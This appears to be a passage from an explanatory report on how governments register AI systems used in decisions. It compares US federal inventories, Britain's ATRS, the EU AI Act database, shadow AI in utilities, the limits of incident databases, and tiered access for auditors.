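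Most matched entries kept their status, so agencies did not drop the label across the board. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that it would be easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process. That question would cover the FBI's triage and the benefits office's scores, but also many trivial uses, so agencies would need a second test for how much is at stake.

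The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power utility, says it has identified no high-impact AI, which it describes as AI that directly affects individual rights or public safety. A demand forecast affects safety only indirectly, through operators' decisions about when to run power stations, so a utility could honestly leave it out of this category.

### What an entry leaves out

Suppose the benefits office were an American agency and had labelled its scoring model high-impact. OMB's form has 23 general fields and nine more for high-impact systems in full use. This is how the office might fill in some of them:

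| What OMB asks | The office's answer | What a reader still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| What are the system's outputs? | A risk score for each claim | How many claims it scores, and which scores lead to a review |
| Who is the vendor, if there is one? | The company that sold the software | Whether it contains another company's model, and which version |
| What data did you use to train or evaluate the model? | Past claims | How accurate the model was on those claims |
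| Have you tested it before deployment? | Yes | What the test found |
| Have you trained the staff who use it? | Yes | How often they override it |
| Can people appeal? | Yes | How many appeal, and how many win |

The office could answer every question on the form truthfully without giving an accuracy figure, an override rate or a model version. None of the questions cover the quantities in the formula for influence, such as the number of decisions or the share the system changes. An entry for a tool that affects 50 people a year can look just like one for a tool that affects five million.

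Brookings found that most inventory entries for 2025 don't say how the agency obtained the system, so the reader can't identify a supplier. Entries for more than 85% of the high-impact systems in use lacked some of the required information about safeguards. FedScoop reports that several agencies added detail around April 2026, when they had to comply with the safety rules or stop using those systems, and that some removed the high-impact label instead.

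OMB works with agencies to check that their submissions fit the form, but this does not establish that they are true or complete. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reviewed 20 agencies' inventories in 2023 and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of them. Brookings also notes that the inventories omit AI used in other agencies by the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting team set up in 2025.

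### Britain's transparency records

The British government publishes records under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS). It announced in February 2024 that departments would have to use the standard, and the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) sets out who must publish.

The British test is broader than the American one. *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS*, the government's current instructions, covers tools that deal directly with the public and tools that have "a significant influence" on decisions with public effect. These include statistical models and other complex algorithms, so an office can't avoid the rule by saying its scoring model isn't AI. The benefits office would clearly have to publish a record.

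Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) gives the example of a tool that pays energy rebates automatically, without an application. The example shows that software acts alone in that scheme, which few recipients would guess.

An organisation can meet its commitment by showing how it plans to publish, so a missing record may only mean that the work is unfinished. Each organisation does its own search for tools to record. The standard is voluntary outside central government. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* to an information request confirms that police forces had submitted only two records, one of them about an exploratory analysis.

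### The EU database

The EU's AI Act treats certain uses of AI as high-risk, such as assessing people's eligibility for benefits or their creditworthiness. Suppliers must register these systems in a database before selling them, and public bodies must register that they use them. A private bank that buys a credit model doesn't have to register its use, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* about the database. The public could therefore find the model in the database without learning which banks rely on it.

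An EU entry could be more useful than an American one for the systems the EU register covers. Suppliers have to attach the instructions for use, and the Act requires these to state the system's accuracy. That figure would come from the supplier's tests, so it could still differ from the accuracy in a particular office.

The public part of the EU AI Act's database has two large gaps. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 49*, systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control are registered in a non-public section that only the Commission and national market surveillance authorities can read. Safety systems for electricity, gas, heating, water, road traffic and digital infrastructure are registered nationally instead, so someone who wanted to know whether one supplier's software runs in waterworks across Europe might have to ask 27 governments. The Act doesn't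 apply to AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

A demand forecast may not be in a national register either. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), AI whose sole purpose is to improve performance or efficiency doesn't perform a safety function. The forecast would count as a safety component only if its failure would endanger people or property, and an operator with plenty of reserves could argue that it wouldn't.

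Suppliers can also decide that a system on the high-risk list is not high-risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work. They still have to register it, but the 2026 regulation removed the field in which they had to summarise their reasons. The public will therefore see which exemption a supplier claims, but not why. Authorities can request the full assessment.

The same regulation postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as benefits, credit and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The delay covers the sections that classify systems and set requirements. The section on registration isn't listed, but in practice a duty to register high-risk systems depends on the rules that define which systems are high-risk.

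Older systems have more time to comply or are exempt. Those intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030. A private lender's model that was on the market before December 2027 is exempt until its supplier significantly changes the design. Because much embedded AI is old, the database could miss many of the systems that have influenced decisions the longest.

### AI that the organisation doesn't know about

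An organisation can't register AI it doesn't know it has. Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026), in *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, interviewed 32 managers and specialists at 27 Australian communications, energy and water organisations. Interviewees at 26 of them said staff used AI without approval. The other organisation had blocked public AI tools early on.

Staff mostly used chatbots to draft documents, look things up and write code. Some had uploaded engineering drawings and spreadsheets. Most of this use is occasional, so it isn't strictly embedded AI, but it can still feed into an organisation's work. For example, staff had used unapproved tools to make training materials.

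AI also arrived through software that the organisations had already approved. Interviewees said that suppliers switched on new AI features without asking, sometimes mentioning them only in small print. One complained that suppliers "change the model whenever they want". AI can therefore become embedded without the customer deciding to adopt it. If an approved document system starts adding a summary to every maintenance request, the summary becomes part of the procedure that day, and the register is out of date.

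Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues found no major incidents and no reports of unapproved AI agents. This is only partly reassuring, because the interviewees often couldn't see the activity they were describing. The same problem affects the figure of 26. Some managers had monitoring data, including one whose software flagged over 1,300 possible data leaks in a month, while others thought it obvious that staff were using AI.

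Bans may make the problem harder to measure. Several interviewees expected staff to respond by using their own phones, where the organisation would have no record. Many organisations therefore offered an approved tool and monitored the use of others, but staff who found the approved tool lacking kept using the others.

### Why incident databases undercount embedded AI

Missing records also make it harder to tell when AI has caused harm. Suppose an engineer at a waterworks asks a chatbot to shorten a maintenance procedure, and the new version leaves out a valve check. Eight months later, a pump fails because no one checked the valve. Investigators find the faulty procedure with the engineer's name on it and no record of the chatbot, so they attribute the failure to human error.

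The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI harmed people or nearly did, relies mostly on news reports. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that finds incidents by scanning the news automatically. A harmful error reaches either collection only if somebody notices it, connects it to AI and gets it into the news:

> reported incidents = harmful errors × share noticed × share traced to AI × share that reach the news

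With invented figures, the same number of harmful errors can produce very different counts:

| | Public chatbot | Benefit screening tool |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful errors | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Noticed | 80% | 30% |
| Traced to AI, if noticed | 100% | 20% |
| Reach the news, if traced | 5% | 10% |
| Reported incidents | 40 | 6 |

In this example, the chatbot appears almost seven times as harmful as the screening tool, even though journalists are twice as likely to cover an error by the tool. The chatbot's users know that they are talking to AI and can save the conversation, while a claimant gets a letter from an office and may not know that AI was involved.

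Incident reports can miss harm or record it late. The Dutch tax authority began using its risk model in 2013, but the parliamentary inquiry didn't report until December 2020. When software wrongly closes a security alert, nobody may notice unless the attacker does visible damage. Harm can also be too small in each case to make the news, as when thousands of honest claimants each wait an extra day.

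The Minab strike was widely reported, but the Pentagon has not published its findings on AI's part in it. Even a full investigation may not settle whether people would have made the same mistake without the software. An editor of an incident database would then have to decide whether to list the strike without knowing whether AI caused it.

Incident databases can also overcount. The AI Incident Database includes Robodebt, which used no machine learning. A single entry may describe anything from one bad answer to a scandal that harmed tens of thousands of families. These databases are useful for learning how systems fail, but you can't tell from their totals whether chatbots or embedded systems do more harm.

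Mandatory reports could fill part of the gap. Under the AI Act, suppliers of high-risk systems will have to report serious incidents to the authorities. They must do so as soon as they establish a causal link between the AI system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and normally within 15 days of learning of the incident. These reports won't depend on news coverage, but somebody will still have to notice the harm and trace it to the system.

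### How researchers find unlisted systems

Researchers can also look for traces of a system in contract notices and spending records, which may name a supplier and describe what an office bought. Tender documents can be especially revealing, because an office has to tell bidders what the software should do. But a contract doesn't show that staff use the system, and a system that the office built itself may have no contract.

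Information requests can provide some of those details. The Public Law Project obtained the British welfare department's analysis of bias this way. Amnesty International UK also used such requests in *Automated Racism* (2025), an investigation of predictive policing which found that at least 33 UK police forces had used systems to predict crime or assess risk. Of these, 32 had used them on places and 11 on individuals.

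The official register had two police records. The comparison isn't exact, because Amnesty counted forces, included past use and used its own definition of a predictive system. It still suggests that voluntary registration missed most police use of such systems.

Court cases can reveal more, because judges can order the parties to hand over documents. The court record in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon describes how defence and intelligence agencies used Claude and what the contract prohibited. The federal inventory excludes all those uses. But lawsuits reveal only the systems that somebody has the money and a legal reason to fight over.

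By comparing two incomplete lists, researchers can estimate how many systems are missing from both. Ecologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to count fish in a lake:

> estimated total = systems in the register × systems in the contracts ÷ systems in both

Suppose a register lists 40 systems. Researchers search contracts and find 25 systems, 10 of which are in the register. The register seems to cover about 40% of systems, so the estimated total is 40 × 25 ÷ 10 = 100. Together the two lists contain 55 different systems, so about 45 would be on neither.

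The estimate is reliable only if being in the register doesn't make a system more or less likely to appear in the contracts. Large and well-known systems are probably more likely to be in both, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Systems that staff use without approval are unlikely to be in either.

### Public, regulator and auditor access

Officials have legitimate reasons to keep some details secret. If a waterworks publishes which version of its software it runs, an attacker can look up that version's known weaknesses. If a welfare office publishes the score that triggers a review, a fraudster can adjust his claim to stay below it. But people can't challenge a system they have never heard of, and secrecy also protects offices whose systems work badly.

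These reasons apply to particular details more than to a system's existence. The Pentagon has demonstrated Maven in public, so an enemy would learn little from an entry that gave its name and purpose. OMB already lets civilian agencies remove sensitive details from a public entry but requires them to publish the rest, and they can't withhold information to hide inefficiency or avoid embarrassment.

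One solution is tiered access, in which more trusted readers see more. It might work like this for the invented benefits office:

| Information | Public | Regulators | Cleared auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose, and where the system enters the decision | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of decisions, error rate and override rate | Rounded figures | Exact figures | Exact figures, with the data behind them |
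| Supplier and model version | Supplier, and date of the last major change | Both | Both |
| Features and review threshold | General description | Yes | Yes |
| Individual files, logs and the working system | No | On request | Yes |

Governments already use parts of this arrangement. Britain's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard template* has a short tier for the general public and a more technical one, though both are published. In the EU, bodies that protect fundamental rights will be able to get documents about a high-risk system through the market surveillance authority. That could include a police system that the public can't see.

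Which tier a detail belongs in depends on the sector. A claimant may need to know who supplied the software that flagged her, and publishing the name does little harm. With a public list of waterworks' suppliers, however, an attacker could see which company to hack to reach the most towns. A regulator needs the list to see whether a single fault could affect all those towns, so for infrastructure the supplier's name may belong in the second tier.

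Governments could at least publish totals for the secret tiers. In the United States, an agency that waives a safety rule for a system it withholds from the public must still report how many such systems it has and how many rules it has waived for each. If the EU published similar counts for its non-public section, citizens would know how many systems their police had registered.

The second tier works only if regulators have the staff to read what they receive, and financial supervisors already struggle to get comparable data on AI. Besides security clearance, auditors in the third tier would need a legal right to draw their own sample, including from the 9,400 claims that no official opened, because the benefits office could otherwise pick 50 good files to show them. They would also need the right to report the results even if the office objected.
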